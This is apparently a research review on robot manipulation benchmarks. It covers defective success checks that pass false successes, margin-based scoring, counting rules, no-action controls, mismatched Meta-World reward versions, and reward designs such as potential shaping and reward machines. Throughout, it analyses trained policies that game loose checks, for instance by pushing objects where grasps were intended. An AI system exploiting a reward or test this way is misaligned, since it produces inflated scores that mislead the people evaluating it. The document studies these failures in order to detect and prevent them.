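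A defect in a check changes a score only if a policy triggers it. Song and colleagues therefore repaired the checks and ran the old and new versions on the same episodes. The table gives some of the results.

| Policy | Suite | Original score | Repaired score | Successes overturned | Failures overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
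| X-VLA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa365 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| Rex-M1 | RoboDojo | 35.5% | 40.0% | 0% | 7.0% |
| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0% | 13.0% |

The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 tasks. On the other two suites, Song and colleagues ran only tasks with a known defect (13 and 11 of them), so the changes there overstate the effect on a whole suite. On RoboTwin, false successes made up a larger share of weaker policies' scores, mostly because they accounted for 3 to 5 percentage points of every policy's score, which is a larger share of 46% than of 94%.

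The repairs did not change the ranking of the policies on any suite, but on RoboDojo, Rex-M1's lead over VPP shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, which is a single episode if each policy ran once on each of the 110 layouts. There were also large changes on individual tasks that the averages do not show. In the bell task, the simulator could report contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so a robot that stopped just above the bell could pass. With the repaired check, π0.5 lost all its successes on this task and X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA lost none. Presses without contact accounted for 92 of the 175 false successes that Song and colleagues corrected on RoboTwin.

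Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, reports much higher rates. In simulation, 47.6% of a two-armed robot's apparent successes at transferring a cube were false, as were 31.8% at inserting a peg. Bedi set up the experiment to produce false successes, so these rates do not estimate how often benchmarks are wrong. A scripted controller did the tasks while Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction. A crude rule flagged successes using only the robot's joint data, with no direct information about where the cube was. Bedi then kept only 500 flagged episodes per task. A benchmark's own check reads the object's position from the simulator and would catch many of these errors.

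Bedi tested which measurements can identify a false success afterwards. A classifier that used only joint velocities caught 97% of the false successes in the cube task and 65% in the peg task. One that used the final camera image caught 99% and 94%. The joint-velocity results are optimistic, because that classifier relied on differences of around one part in a thousand, which real sensor noise would hide. Joint data alone may not be enough to audit recorded episodes, so auditors should keep the images or the object positions.

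### Near misses and narrow passes

A pass or a fail doesn't record how close the episode came to the threshold. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, measure this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Each requirement gets a margin, which is positive if the robot meets it and negative if it doesn't. For the plain distance check, the margin is

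ρ = ε − ‖o − g‖

that is, the tolerance minus the object's distance from its goal. An object 3 cm from its goal has a margin of +2 cm if the tolerance is 5 cm. When a task has several conditions, the margin is the smallest of theirs, because the task fails as soon as one condition does. If a condition must hold for a whole second, the margin is the smallest value during that second.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran four vision-language-action models on 40 LIBERO tasks. In one task, the robot has to put two mugs on two plates, and the centre of each mug must be less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate. VLA-Adapter succeeded in 50 of 50 episodes and π0.5 in 45. But all five of π0.5's failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, with both mugs standing on their plates. Counting these as successes raises π0.5's success rate from 90% to 100%.

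The difference between the two models was weak evidence to begin with. Both were tested on the same 50 starting arrangements. If two equally good models had different outcomes on five of those, one of them would succeed on all five about 6% of the time by chance.

Narrow passes need the same scrutiny as near misses. When the robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket, VLA-Adapter passed one episode by 0.056 mm and OpenVLA failed one by 14.9 mm, although the pudding ended up in much the same place, just inside the edge. A person would probably accept both or reject both. OpenVLA's worst failure, by 448.5 mm, would still be a failure under any reasonable tolerance, because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead.

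Reporting a separate margin for each condition can also show why an episode failed. In RoboDojo's bowl-stacking task, π0.5 got the same partial score in all six of its failed episodes. In one, the bowls were stacked but the arms had not returned to their starting positions, while in another the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit picked these cases to show what their tool can do, so a correction from 90% to 100% is not typical. A large margin doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a can that the robot has pushed to the exact centre of its goal has the largest possible margin.

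### Stricter tasks and the quality of movement

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaFine, a benchmark that adds requirements a distance check leaves out. The robot must touch the right part of an object and move it in the right way. If the instruction is to grasp a bottle by its cap, for example, grasping the body is a failure. Of seven policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task, the best scored 80% on grasping the right part, whereas standard suites often report more than 95% for grasping an object. The best scores on other tasks were 85% for toggling a part, 68% for pressing one and 12% for a task requiring constrained rotation.

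The 15-point gap can't be attributed to grasps on the wrong part, because the two figures come from different tasks, with different policies and training data. Isolating that effect would require scoring the same episodes twice, with and without the requirement to touch the right part. Xu and colleagues claim that conventional benchmarks inflate capabilities "by up to 70%", but that figure also includes the effect of changing the scene. Under severe lighting changes, the best policy's score on grasping the right part fell from 80% to 15%, which is a serious weakness but is unrelated to a loose success check.

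*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) keeps the success rate and adds measures of how well the robot moved, including the length of its path, its jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes), and the number of collisions and slipped objects. On eight two-armed tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was also best in 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures (33%), about twice the rate expected from picking one of the six policies at random. A high success rate is therefore only weak evidence that a policy moves well.

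In the box-packing task, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of episodes and ACT, a smaller policy trained only on that task, succeeded in 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. But ACT's hand travelled 1.7 m on average, compared with 4.6 m for π0.5, and ACT's jerk was a quarter of π0.5's. Someone choosing a policy for a robot that works near people might well prefer ACT.

These measures can also mislead. ACT moved with less jerk than the human demonstrators on all eight tasks, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to smoothing by the model, not to better control. GR00T had no slipped objects on the cube handover task, but it also never succeeded and got through only about 1% of the task. A policy that pushed every object instead of gripping it would also record no slips, because an object has to be in the gripper to slip out.

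Quality measures depend on the choice of threshold, just as success does. Mensah and Kress-Gazit monitored the force on the robot while it switched on a stove and put a pot on top. They used a limit of 140 N, based on a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded it in 42 of its 49 successful episodes and π0.5 in 47 of 50. When they allowed peaks of up to 280 N for no more than half a second, the numbers fell to 15 and 12.

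### Wrong results and wrong methods

An episode has the wrong result if the world does not end up as the instruction requires. It has the wrong method if the result is right but the robot achieved it in a way the instruction or the designers rule out. The audits mix the two, so their error rates can't be added together or compared directly.

| Episode | Result | Method | Original verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
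| Gripper stops just above the bell | wrong | no press at all | success |
| Mug stands on its plate, a few millimetres too far from the centre | right | as intended | failure |
| Robot holds a roller in one gripper when the instruction requires two | roller is held | wrong | success |
| Robot presses the stove button with excessive force | right | as intended, but rough | success |
| Robot pushes a can next to a pot | right | differs from the demonstrations | success |

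Song and colleagues judge each episode by its instruction, so they count the bell and the roller as errors but would not count the pushed can. Their finding that 3% to 10% of successes on RoboTwin are false therefore does not show how many successes are shortcuts like pushing the can. A suite could pass their audit with no defects even if policies pushed every object they were expected to lift.

### Estimating the rate of intended success

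A reader who cares about the method can correct a score with one extra number, the share of successes in which the robot used the intended behaviour:

intended success rate = reported success rate × share of successes that used the intended behaviour

Suppose a policy scores 90% on a task meant to test grasping. Someone watches 50 of its successes, chosen at random, and finds that the robot grasped the object in 30 and pushed it in 20. Grasping accounts for 60% of the sampled successes, so the policy succeeds by grasping, as intended, in an estimated 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of all trials.

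Fifty episodes are a small sample, so the estimate is rough. For a share q measured on n episodes, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(q(1 − q)/n)

With q = 0.6 and n = 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true share could be from 46% to 74%. Multiplying by 0.90 gives an intended success rate of roughly 42% to 66%. The uncertainty in the 90% adds little, since even if it came from only 100 episodes, the range would widen to about 41% to 67%. Watching 200 successes instead of 50 would narrow the range to about 48% to 60%.

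When a score is an average over several tasks, the choice of which successful episodes to watch affects the estimate of the intended success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds every time on one task but grasps in only half of those successes, and succeeds 20% of the time on a second task and always grasps. Its intended success rates are 50% and 20%, an average of 35%. Someone who watches the same number of successes from each task will find that 75% are grasps. Multiplying that by the average score of 60% gives 45%, which is too high. Drawing at random from all the successes gives the right answer, because the first task then supplies five times as many episodes as the second. Correcting each task's score separately before averaging also works.

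The formula leaves failures alone, which is reasonable if the check never rejects a good episode. If it does, a similar correction for the result is

corrected rate = R · (1 − a) + (1 − R) · b

where R is the reported rate, a the share of successes that were false and b the share of failures that should have passed. For VPP on RoboDojo, R is 0.30, a is 0 and b is 0.13, which gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.13 = 39.1%, the repaired score in Song and colleagues' results.

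Counting only the successes that used the intended method can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second policy has a reported success rate of 75% on the same task, and 48 of its 50 watched successes are grasps. Its intended success rate is 0.75 × 0.96 = 72%, against 54% for the first policy, whose reported rate was 90%. The second policy's lead of 18 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The first policy would still be ahead only if more than 40 of its 50 watched successes had been grasps.

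Such reversals are more likely with shortcuts than with the defects that Song and colleagues repaired. On RoboTwin, the repairs lowered every policy's score by similar amounts, between 2.7 and 3.9 points, so the order did not change. But one policy may push the object nearly every time while another nearly always grasps it. On the task of moving a can next to a pot, SimpleVLA-RL scored 61.2% and π0 scored 41.0%. Counting only successes with a grasp would reverse that order if π0 always grasped the can and SimpleVLA-RL did so in fewer than 67% of its successes.

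The person watching the episodes should write down what counts as the intended behaviour before starting, and should not know which policy produced each one. Borderline cases are common. For example, a robot may tip a can against its fingers and half drag, half carry it. Someone who hopes one policy will win can easily classify such episodes in its favour.

### When during an episode a success counts

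Papers that use the same check may still apply it at different times. The table gives four common rules.

| Rule | An episode is a success if | A puck that slides through the goal region and stops beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First success | the check passes at any step, and the episode ends there | passes |
| Any-time | the check passes at any step, and the episode runs on | passes |
| Final-step | the check passes at the last step | fails |
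| Persistence | the check passes without a break for a set time, such as one second | fails if it crosses quickly |

Ending an episode at the first success gives the same score as letting it run and counting a success at any point, because the robot behaves identically up to the first success. But if the simulator stops there, nobody can tell later from the recording whether the object stayed where it was.

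Final-step counting can be stricter or more lenient than persistence. A robot that places a puck correctly and then nudges it out of the goal region in the last second passes under the persistence rule but fails under the final-step rule. The results are reversed if the puck slides into the region only at the last step.

The rule for counting successes can change a score a great deal. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes on the two-mug task when an episode counted as a success the first time it passed the check. Mensah and Kress-Gazit replayed those 47 episodes and let the policy continue for one more second. The mugs stayed in acceptable positions for the whole second in only 16. In one episode, the mug had touched its plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm.

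The replays do not establish that the policy's real success rate is 32%, because they ended after one second, and a robot that lifts a mug again may put it down properly a moment later. Song and colleagues found evidence that this happens. In ten RoboTwin tasks, the check could pass while the object was still in the gripper. When they let those episodes continue with the gripper still commanded to open, the object ended up in the right place all ten times. They also found a stack of three blocks that passed the check and was falling within 60 milliseconds. First-success counting scores both kinds of episode as successes.

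Song and colleagues' repaired checks require the conditions to hold for one second, which can happen at any point up to the time limit, so a robot does not fail because of a brief false start. Across the five policies on RoboTwin, the one-second requirement overturned 50 successes that did not last.

Published success rates follow different rules. *Chunking the Critic* (Tian, Celik and Neumann, 2025) counts success on Meta-World only at the final step. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* gives credit on its long ManiSkill tasks as soon as the robot reaches the goal. A policy that reaches the goal and then drifts away would pass the ManiSkill tests and fail the Meta-World ones.

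*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* uses two rules for counting success, each for a different purpose. When it checks individual skills before the long tasks, it scores the state after a fixed time. In one task, the reports from these checks led the system to a worse skill, and success fell from 8 of 8 episodes to 1 of 8. The checks also started from different situations than the robot later faced, so the counting rule may be only part of the explanation.

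### Control runs

A success rate is easier to interpret alongside the rates for a robot that takes no action and one that acts at random. Fu and colleagues ran both on each of their tasks, including a cube task whose test could pass a robot that never moved the cube. The table gives some of the success rates they measured, each from 150 episodes.

| Task | No action | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
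| Cube, original check | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Cube, check also tests the gripper's position | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| ToolHang | 22.7% | 26.0% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Push-T | 0% | 1.3% |

A policy that scored 45% on the original cube check would have done no better than a robot that was switched off. LeWM, an earlier model that Fu and colleagues used for comparison, scored 2.8% on Transport. Doing nothing scores 3.3% there, so LeWM's score is not evidence of even a small amount of skill.

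If the policy passes every episode that a motionless robot would pass, the share of the remaining episodes that it solves is

(R − f) / (1 − f)

where R is its score and f is the score for no action. On ToolHang, LeWM's 35.4% becomes 16%, and the 94.7% of Fu and colleagues' own model becomes 93%. The assumption is safe for episodes that start within the tolerance if the first pass counts, since they succeed before the robot moves.

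These control scores depend on the test setup. In the runs above, the goal was only 25 steps away. When the robot had to complete the whole ToolHang task, doing nothing scored 0%.

Neither control can distinguish a push from a grasp, though a high score for random actions would suggest that bumping the object is enough. A more direct control would be to run the trained policy with its gripper held shut. If it still succeeds about as often, the task does not require a grasp. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a policy trained with a working gripper may be clumsy without one, even if pushing would be enough. A high score could also be misleading, because the arm might still manage to grasp the object. In the 2015 project, a simulated arm with a disabled gripper forced its fingers open against a box and picked it up.

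A third kind of control changes the instruction. In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the same starting scene several times and named a different target object each time. Ten policies trained on RoboTwin followed every version of the instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 scenes. Choosing objects at random would succeed in 16%, and an agent based on GPT-6 succeeded in 88%, so the instructions were feasible. The policies did worse than chance because they tended to go for the same object whatever the instruction was, which can never satisfy every version.

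Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they changed which part of an object the robot was told to grasp. None of the five vision-language-action models they tested ever succeeded with the new instruction. When a scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can score well by repeating what it learned to do in that scene, and the success rate alone won't show whether it is following the instruction.

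### Mixed reward versions in Meta-World

Two Meta-World scores may not be comparable even if both papers used the same check and the same counting rule. For years, papers copied one another's results without noting whether the V1 or the V2 rewards had produced them. McLean and colleagues reran three algorithms on a set of ten tasks with both versions of the rewards. The published scores in the table all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, one of the three algorithms.

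| Algorithm | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SM | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

MOORE's published score, which is 17 points higher than SM's, came from V2, while SM's published score almost exactly matches its V1 result. When both are trained on V2, SM is slightly ahead, and on V1 it leads by 10 points. MOORE's published 12-point lead on the full set of 50 tasks also disappears.

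PaCo's scores differ the most between the two reward sets, but its published score is higher than either rerun, so the reward version can't fully explain the published score. Implementation details probably matter too. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version of the benchmark they used and run their own baselines instead of copying numbers from earlier papers.

### What a paper should report

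Most of what a reader needs fits into a few lines per suite:

- the version of the benchmark, including the reward set and any changes to the success checks
- the number of successes and episodes for each task, and the time limit
- the counting rule, and whether the episode continued after the first success
- the success rates for no action and random actions under the same rule
- the intended behaviour, if the paper claims a skill such as grasping, with the number of successes someone watched and the number that used it

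If researchers also publish the recorded episodes with object positions and contacts, others can apply a stricter check later without rerunning the policy. The recordings should extend past the first success.

None of this takes much time or money compared with training a policy. SimAudit took 18 minutes and $0.78 per task. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's monitoring lengthened the control loop by about 18%. A LIBERO episode lasts at most 26 seconds on the longer tasks, so watching 50 takes less than half an hour, and for many tasks a script could do the counting.

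For an imaginary policy, the result might read: "The policy moved the can to its goal in 450 of 500 episodes, counting an episode as a success once the can first reached the goal. A policy that does nothing succeeded in 5 of 500. In 50 successes chosen at random, the policy grasped the can in 30 and pushed it in 20, so we estimate that it picks up and places the can in 54% of episodes (95% interval 42% to 66%)."

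## Writing a goal-based reward that requires the intended behaviour

Counting pushes and grasps shows how often a policy takes a shortcut, but more training on the same reward won't stop it from doing so. The designers have to change either the reward or the scene. Suppose the designers of the dial task want the robot to hold the dial through the full half turn. They could give it a bonus for grasping the dial, describe the goal state more fully, add a condition on the path, or rebuild the dial so that pushing no longer turns it. These remedies are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

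### Paying the robot for taking hold

A bonus is the easiest thing to add to a reward, and one kind of bonus is safe in a precise sense. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, potential-based shaping, starts from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to every state. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

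F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Direct shaping would pay out the value of Φ itself at every step, whereas this form pays only for an improvement, a contrast that *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws for walking robots. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every other term in the middle of the sum, which leaves only

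γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end of every episode, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

For the dial, let the potential Φ be 5 while the fingers hold the dial and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the robot gets 4.95 for taking hold, loses 0.05 at every step it holds on, and loses 5 when it lets go or the episode ends. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero. In the earlier example, where a push earned 174 points more than a grasp, the push would still earn 174 points more under any potential.

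The guarantee fails if Φ is not set to 0 at the end of the episode. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the final potential remains in the return, but after 150 steps 22% remains, which is enough to favour a robot that happens to finish with the dial in its hand.

Shaping can still affect what the robot learns, because a policy in training is far from optimal. An early reward for gripping might lead it to practise grips before it discovers pushing. Ng and colleagues recommend shaping for this purpose, and show how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals. But if pushing scores at least as well as gripping under the final objective, nothing in the reward keeps the policy gripping once it has learned to push.

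A bonus that makes the push a worse choice therefore has to be of another kind, and Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind can make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The obvious candidate is a flat bonus, b, for every step in which the robot holds the dial. Suppose a finished turn earns 1 and ends the episode. A robot that pushes the dial finishes at step 40. A robot that grips it takes hold at step 20 and finishes at step 70.

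| What the robot does | Discounted return |
| --- | --- |
| Pushes the dial round | 0.669 |
| Holds the dial and turns it | 0.495 + 32.3b |
| Holds the dial and never turns it | 81.1b |

The held turn has the highest return only if the per-step bonus b is between 0.0054 and 0.0101. Below that range, the push has the highest return, and above it, the robot does best by holding the dial still for the rest of the 500 steps. A bonus of 0.1 per step, a tenth of the reward of 1, would give a return of 8.1 for holding still and 3.7 for finishing. The upper limit is close to 1 − γ, so it shrinks as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

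Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two other examples of the problem seen in the Lego arm that held its brick but never stacked it. A bicycle that gets a bonus for staying upright may ride in circles if turning towards its destination is risky, and a robot footballer may get more reward for touching the ball than it could for scoring.

### A fuller goal state

Changing the goal state changes the final objective, so it can remove a shortcut that potential-based shaping cannot. The simplest change to the dial task is to score the joint angle instead of the marker's distance from its target. The table compares the two rewards, using the illustrative 5 cm radius for the marker and the lever task's tolerance of 7.5 degrees for the angle. The hand and gripper factors are again 1, and the margin for the angle is 172.5 degrees, the difference between the starting angle and the tolerance.

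| Dial turned by | Reward from marker distance | Reward from joint angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60° | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 92° | 10 | 3.4 |
| 135° | 10 | 7.0 |
| 172.5° | 10 | 10 |

The reward now covers the second half of the turn, which encourages the robot to complete it, and the change takes almost no work. Yu and colleagues did something similar for Meta-World's door-opening task, where the reward for the door's angle reaches its full value once the door is within about 29 degrees of a 120-degree opening. They also reduce the rewards for the hammering and nut-and-peg assembly tasks if the object tilts, so orientation is not hard to include either.

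A closed fist that pushes the dial all the way round still gets full marks. To exclude it, the designers could require a hold in the goal state as well:

success if |θ − 180°| < 7.5° and the inside of both fingers touches the dial

Here θ is the angle the dial has turned. The fist fails this check, but a robot that shoves the dial round and then takes hold of it passes. The requirement also makes no sense for tasks that end with letting go. A robot that carries a can to a pot and puts it down should finish with an open hand, and so should one that pushes the can there and backs away, so the final state may not show which method the robot used.

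Requiring the object to be at rest helps against flicks and slides, and the simulator provides the object's speed. But a dial that hits a stop and bounces back has zero speed at the instant it reverses, so the designers would have to require the object to stay still for several steps, which is already a condition on its path.

Each extra requirement also makes success rarer. Suppose random pushing leaves a box within its position tolerance in 5% of attempts. If the box must also point within 15 degrees of a given direction, and all directions are equally likely, success falls to about 0.4%. With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, the share of groups with at least one success to learn from would drop from 34% to 3%. A hold is even rarer. In Huber and colleagues' best scene, random movement produced a grasp about 0.06% of the time.

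Hindsight relabelling works better, in at least one respect, when the goal records whether the fingers hold the object. A knocked box can then serve only as an example of reaching a goal where the box is free, so the policy no longer learns from knocks how to reach goals where the box is held. However, it gets no examples of reaching those goals until it first manages to hold the box.

### Why the present state is not enough

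A path condition has to be true during the episode, not just at its end. *GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction in a planner that uses a vision-language model to write geometric constraints for each stage of a task. Sub-goal constraints apply only at the end of a movement, while path constraints apply throughout. The planner first solves for the end position, then places control points between start and end and adjusts each one to reduce any violation of the path constraints. The planner doesn't train a policy, so it doesn't have to express the constraints as a reward.

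Logic offers a compact way to write the dial's condition. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's monitoring tool includes the operator "since": the formula "A since B" is true if B was true at some earlier step and A has been true at every step after it. The condition for the dial is then

θ is within 7.5° of 180°, and (held since the dial was at its starting angle)

Checking such formulas takes little time. In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tests on LIBERO, evaluating the specifications took about 0.5 milliseconds per step and reading the simulator's state took 3.3, compared with 15.7 for running the policy and 7.2 for running the simulation. They used the formulas to evaluate trained policies but did not use them in training.

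There is a mathematical obstacle to turning this condition into a reward that depends only on the present state, as Meta-World's designers wanted. Suppose the turn is split into two halves, and the robot has its fingers around the dial at the halfway point whatever it did before. For example, it might have pushed the dial that far and then gripped it. The robot can make the full turn in four ways.

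| First half | Second half | Return the designers want | Return they can get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| held | held | 1 | a + b |
| held | pushed | 0 | a + b′ |
| pushed | held | 0 | a′ + b |
| pushed | pushed | 0 | a′ + b′ |

Here a and a′ are the discounted rewards collected in the first half with and without a hold, and b and b′ are the same for the second half. b must be the same in the first and third rows, because the robot passes through identical states in the second half of both. The first two rows then require b − b′ = 1 and the last two require b − b′ = 0, so no reward of this kind can satisfy both.

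*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that such limits are general. The paper considers rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A task can be specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole episodes, and for each of these there are environments and tasks that no such reward can express.

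One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, a reward that makes "always north" and "always east" equally good also makes some mixtures of the two just as good. Whether a move is right depends on the earlier moves, which the state doesn't contain.

These failures also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists. The algorithm requires a finite environment with known dynamics, so applying it to a simulated arm would mean dividing the arm's continuous movements into a manageable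 number of states.

This obstacle applies only to strict pass-or-fail scoring. A reward that depends only on the present step can still rank the fully held turn first, for instance by giving 1 for each half of the turn that the robot makes while holding the object. The four returns are then 2, 1, 1 and 0. Abel and colleagues likewise find that more tasks can be expressed if the acceptable policies only have to beat the others and don't have to be equally good.

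But partial credit can make the intended behaviour earn less than a partly correct one if the intended behaviour often fails. Suppose holding the dial for the whole turn earns 2 points, but an attempt to do so works only 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. Holding the dial for the first half and shoving it through the second always works and earns 1 point. The full attempt averages 0.8 points, so the policy learns to let go halfway. Under pass-or-fail scoring, with 1 point for holding the dial throughout, the full attempt would average 0.4 points and the half-held turn would earn nothing.

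Rewarding every degree the robot turns the dial while holding it is finer-grained but creates a loophole. The robot can turn the dial forwards in its fingers, knock it back with its fist, and earn the same reward again. To prevent this, the designers need a penalty for turning backwards that is at least as large as the reward for turning forwards. They could instead heavily penalise any turning without a hold, but a clumsy robot would incur that penalty often in early training and might learn to leave the dial alone, as some of Andrychowicz and colleagues' policies learned not to touch the box.

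### A reward machine for the dial

Adding the missing history to the state gets around the obstacle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their counterexamples with a simple procedure for building a richer state. A path condition often needs only a few bits of memory.

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) supply that memory with a reward machine, a small diagram of states and arrows that runs alongside the simulator. At each step, a labelling function detects which of a few chosen events have just happened. The machine then follows the matching arrow to its next state and gives the reward attached to that arrow. In their running example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine from its first state to its second, and reaching the office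 from there earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward, whatever state the machine is in.

The dial needs three states: free, held, and turned while held.

| Machine state | Event at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| free | fingers hold the dial, which is at its starting angle | held | 0 |
| free | anything else | free | 0 |
| held | fingers still hold the dial, which is short of its target | held | 0 |
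| held | fingers lose the dial | free | 0 |
| held | fingers still hold the dial, which is within 7.5° of its target | turned while held (episode ends) | 1 |

A robot that grips the dial at step 20 and turns it in its fingers moves the machine to "held" and gets a reward of 1 when the dial reaches the target angle. If the robot shoves the dial round and then grips it, the machine stays in "free" because the dial is no longer near its starting angle. If the robot grips the dial, turns it by 60 degrees, lets go and shoves it the rest of the way, the machine drops back to "free" and can't return to "held" until the robot puts the dial back. Pushing the dial brings no reward and no penalty.

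This reward depends on history as well as the current state of the simulated arm and dial. Including the machine's state in the environment's state removes that dependence, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms still apply, but the policy must receive the machine's state as an input. For a Meta-World policy, that would add three numbers to the usual 39. A vision-language-action model would also need extra input, because a picture of fingers around a half-turned dial looks the same whatever happened before. Meta-World's first rewards also recorded whether the gripper had closed, but used this to prescribe a sequence of movements.

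The reward machine gives a reward only at the end, which makes learning slow. Toro Icarte and colleagues speed it up by giving the learning algorithm the machine's rules, so it can calculate the reward any recorded step would have received in each machine state. For example, if the robot shoved the dial to 170 degrees and then gripped it, the algorithm can still learn from the steps that follow by calculating their rewards as if the machine had been in "held". This resembles hindsight relabelling, but it changes the recorded history instead of the goal. It doesn't reward the shove, because the policy receives the actual machine state as input.

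Reward machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite number of states can track, so they can't count without an upper bound. They can still handle the dial, or require stillness over 20 steps, which takes about 20 states. Classical reward machines also give fixed rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises them to rewards that vary randomly.

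### Changing the scene

Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and make the shortcut physically impossible. This works even when the reward depends only on where the object ends up, and nobody has to define a hold in code. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' pick-and-place task, raising the goal above the table prevented the shortcut but made exploration much harder.

A barrier can make lifting necessary only if the robot cannot push the object around it. Two Meta-World tasks require the robot to move a puck past a wall. Yu and colleagues' reward guides the puck over the wall in one task and around its side in the other, where the robot pushes the puck the whole way. A short wall therefore lengthens the push but doesn't prevent it, whereas a raised rim around the goal would force the robot to lift the puck.

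Making the dial stiffer prevents only one form of pushing. In the earlier example of a stiff dial, the straight push stalled too early to pass even the original check, but a closed fist that followed the dial's arc still succeeded. Raising the stiffness further doesn't help, because the fist and the grip need the same force at the same radius. With the arm limited to 10 newtons, neither can turn a dial stiffer than 0.5 newton-metres.

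A better design is a dial that turns only while it is pulled out by a centimetre against a spring, like some childproof knobs. The robot can't pull the dial with a fist, so it has to grip the dial and hold on while turning it. The physics then enforces the path condition, and the reward needs no memory. Meta-World's arm, which can't rotate its hand, could in principle do this by closing its fingers on the dial, pulling, and moving in an arc. It might also pull the dial out by hooking a fingertip behind the rim, so the designers would have to shape the dial to prevent that.

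A new scene is a new task, so scores on the pull-out dial would not be comparable with scores on the old one, and a policy that does well on it may still push ordinary dials. The new task is also harder to learn, because the dial will not turn until the robot grips and pulls it, so early attempts give the robot no sign of progress.

Training on a mixture of scenes would let the robot learn to push where pushing works and grip where it doesn't, which may be what a user wants. However, Abel and colleagues warn that a single reward may not be able to express a task across several environments, even if the task can be expressed in each one separately.

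### What each condition accepts and forbids

The table applies the stricter rules to five ways of turning the dial. The last column combines the joint-angle check with the pull-out dial.

| Episode | Original check | Joint angle | Joint angle and a hold at the end | Reward machine | Pull-out dial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fingers hold the dial for the whole half turn | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
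| Straight push stops at 92° | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Closed fist pushes the dial round | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Closed fist pushes the dial round, then the fingers take hold | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Fingers turn the dial halfway, let go, take a new hold and finish | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The last row shows how a condition can forbid a good method. People often let go of a stiff knob and take a new grip, and nothing in the instruction to turn the dial rules this out. The reward machine rejects it because any release counts as a failure to hold. The pull-out dial allows it because the dial locks in place while the grip changes.

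The designers could repair the machine by letting the robot release the dial as long as the dial doesn't turn while it is released. They would then need a threshold for what counts as turning, because a simulated dial is never perfectly still. With a threshold of 1 degree per step, a fist that nudges the dial by 0.9 degrees per step stays below it and completes the half turn in 200 of the 500 steps. A running total of all the turning done without a hold would close that loophole. The simulator can keep this total as an ordinary variable, but the policy's observations must include it too.

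Strict conditions can also penalise the robot for measurement errors. Suppose the simulator randomly fails to register contact in 1% of the steps in which the fingers are holding the dial. A 50-step turn would finish without a dropout only about 60% of the time, and the machine would fail the rest. Allowing up to three steps of lost contact would almost eliminate these false failures. But an arm that moves 1 cm per step can push a point on the marker's circle about 34 degrees in three steps, so six short shoves with a momentary grip between them would pass as one held turn.

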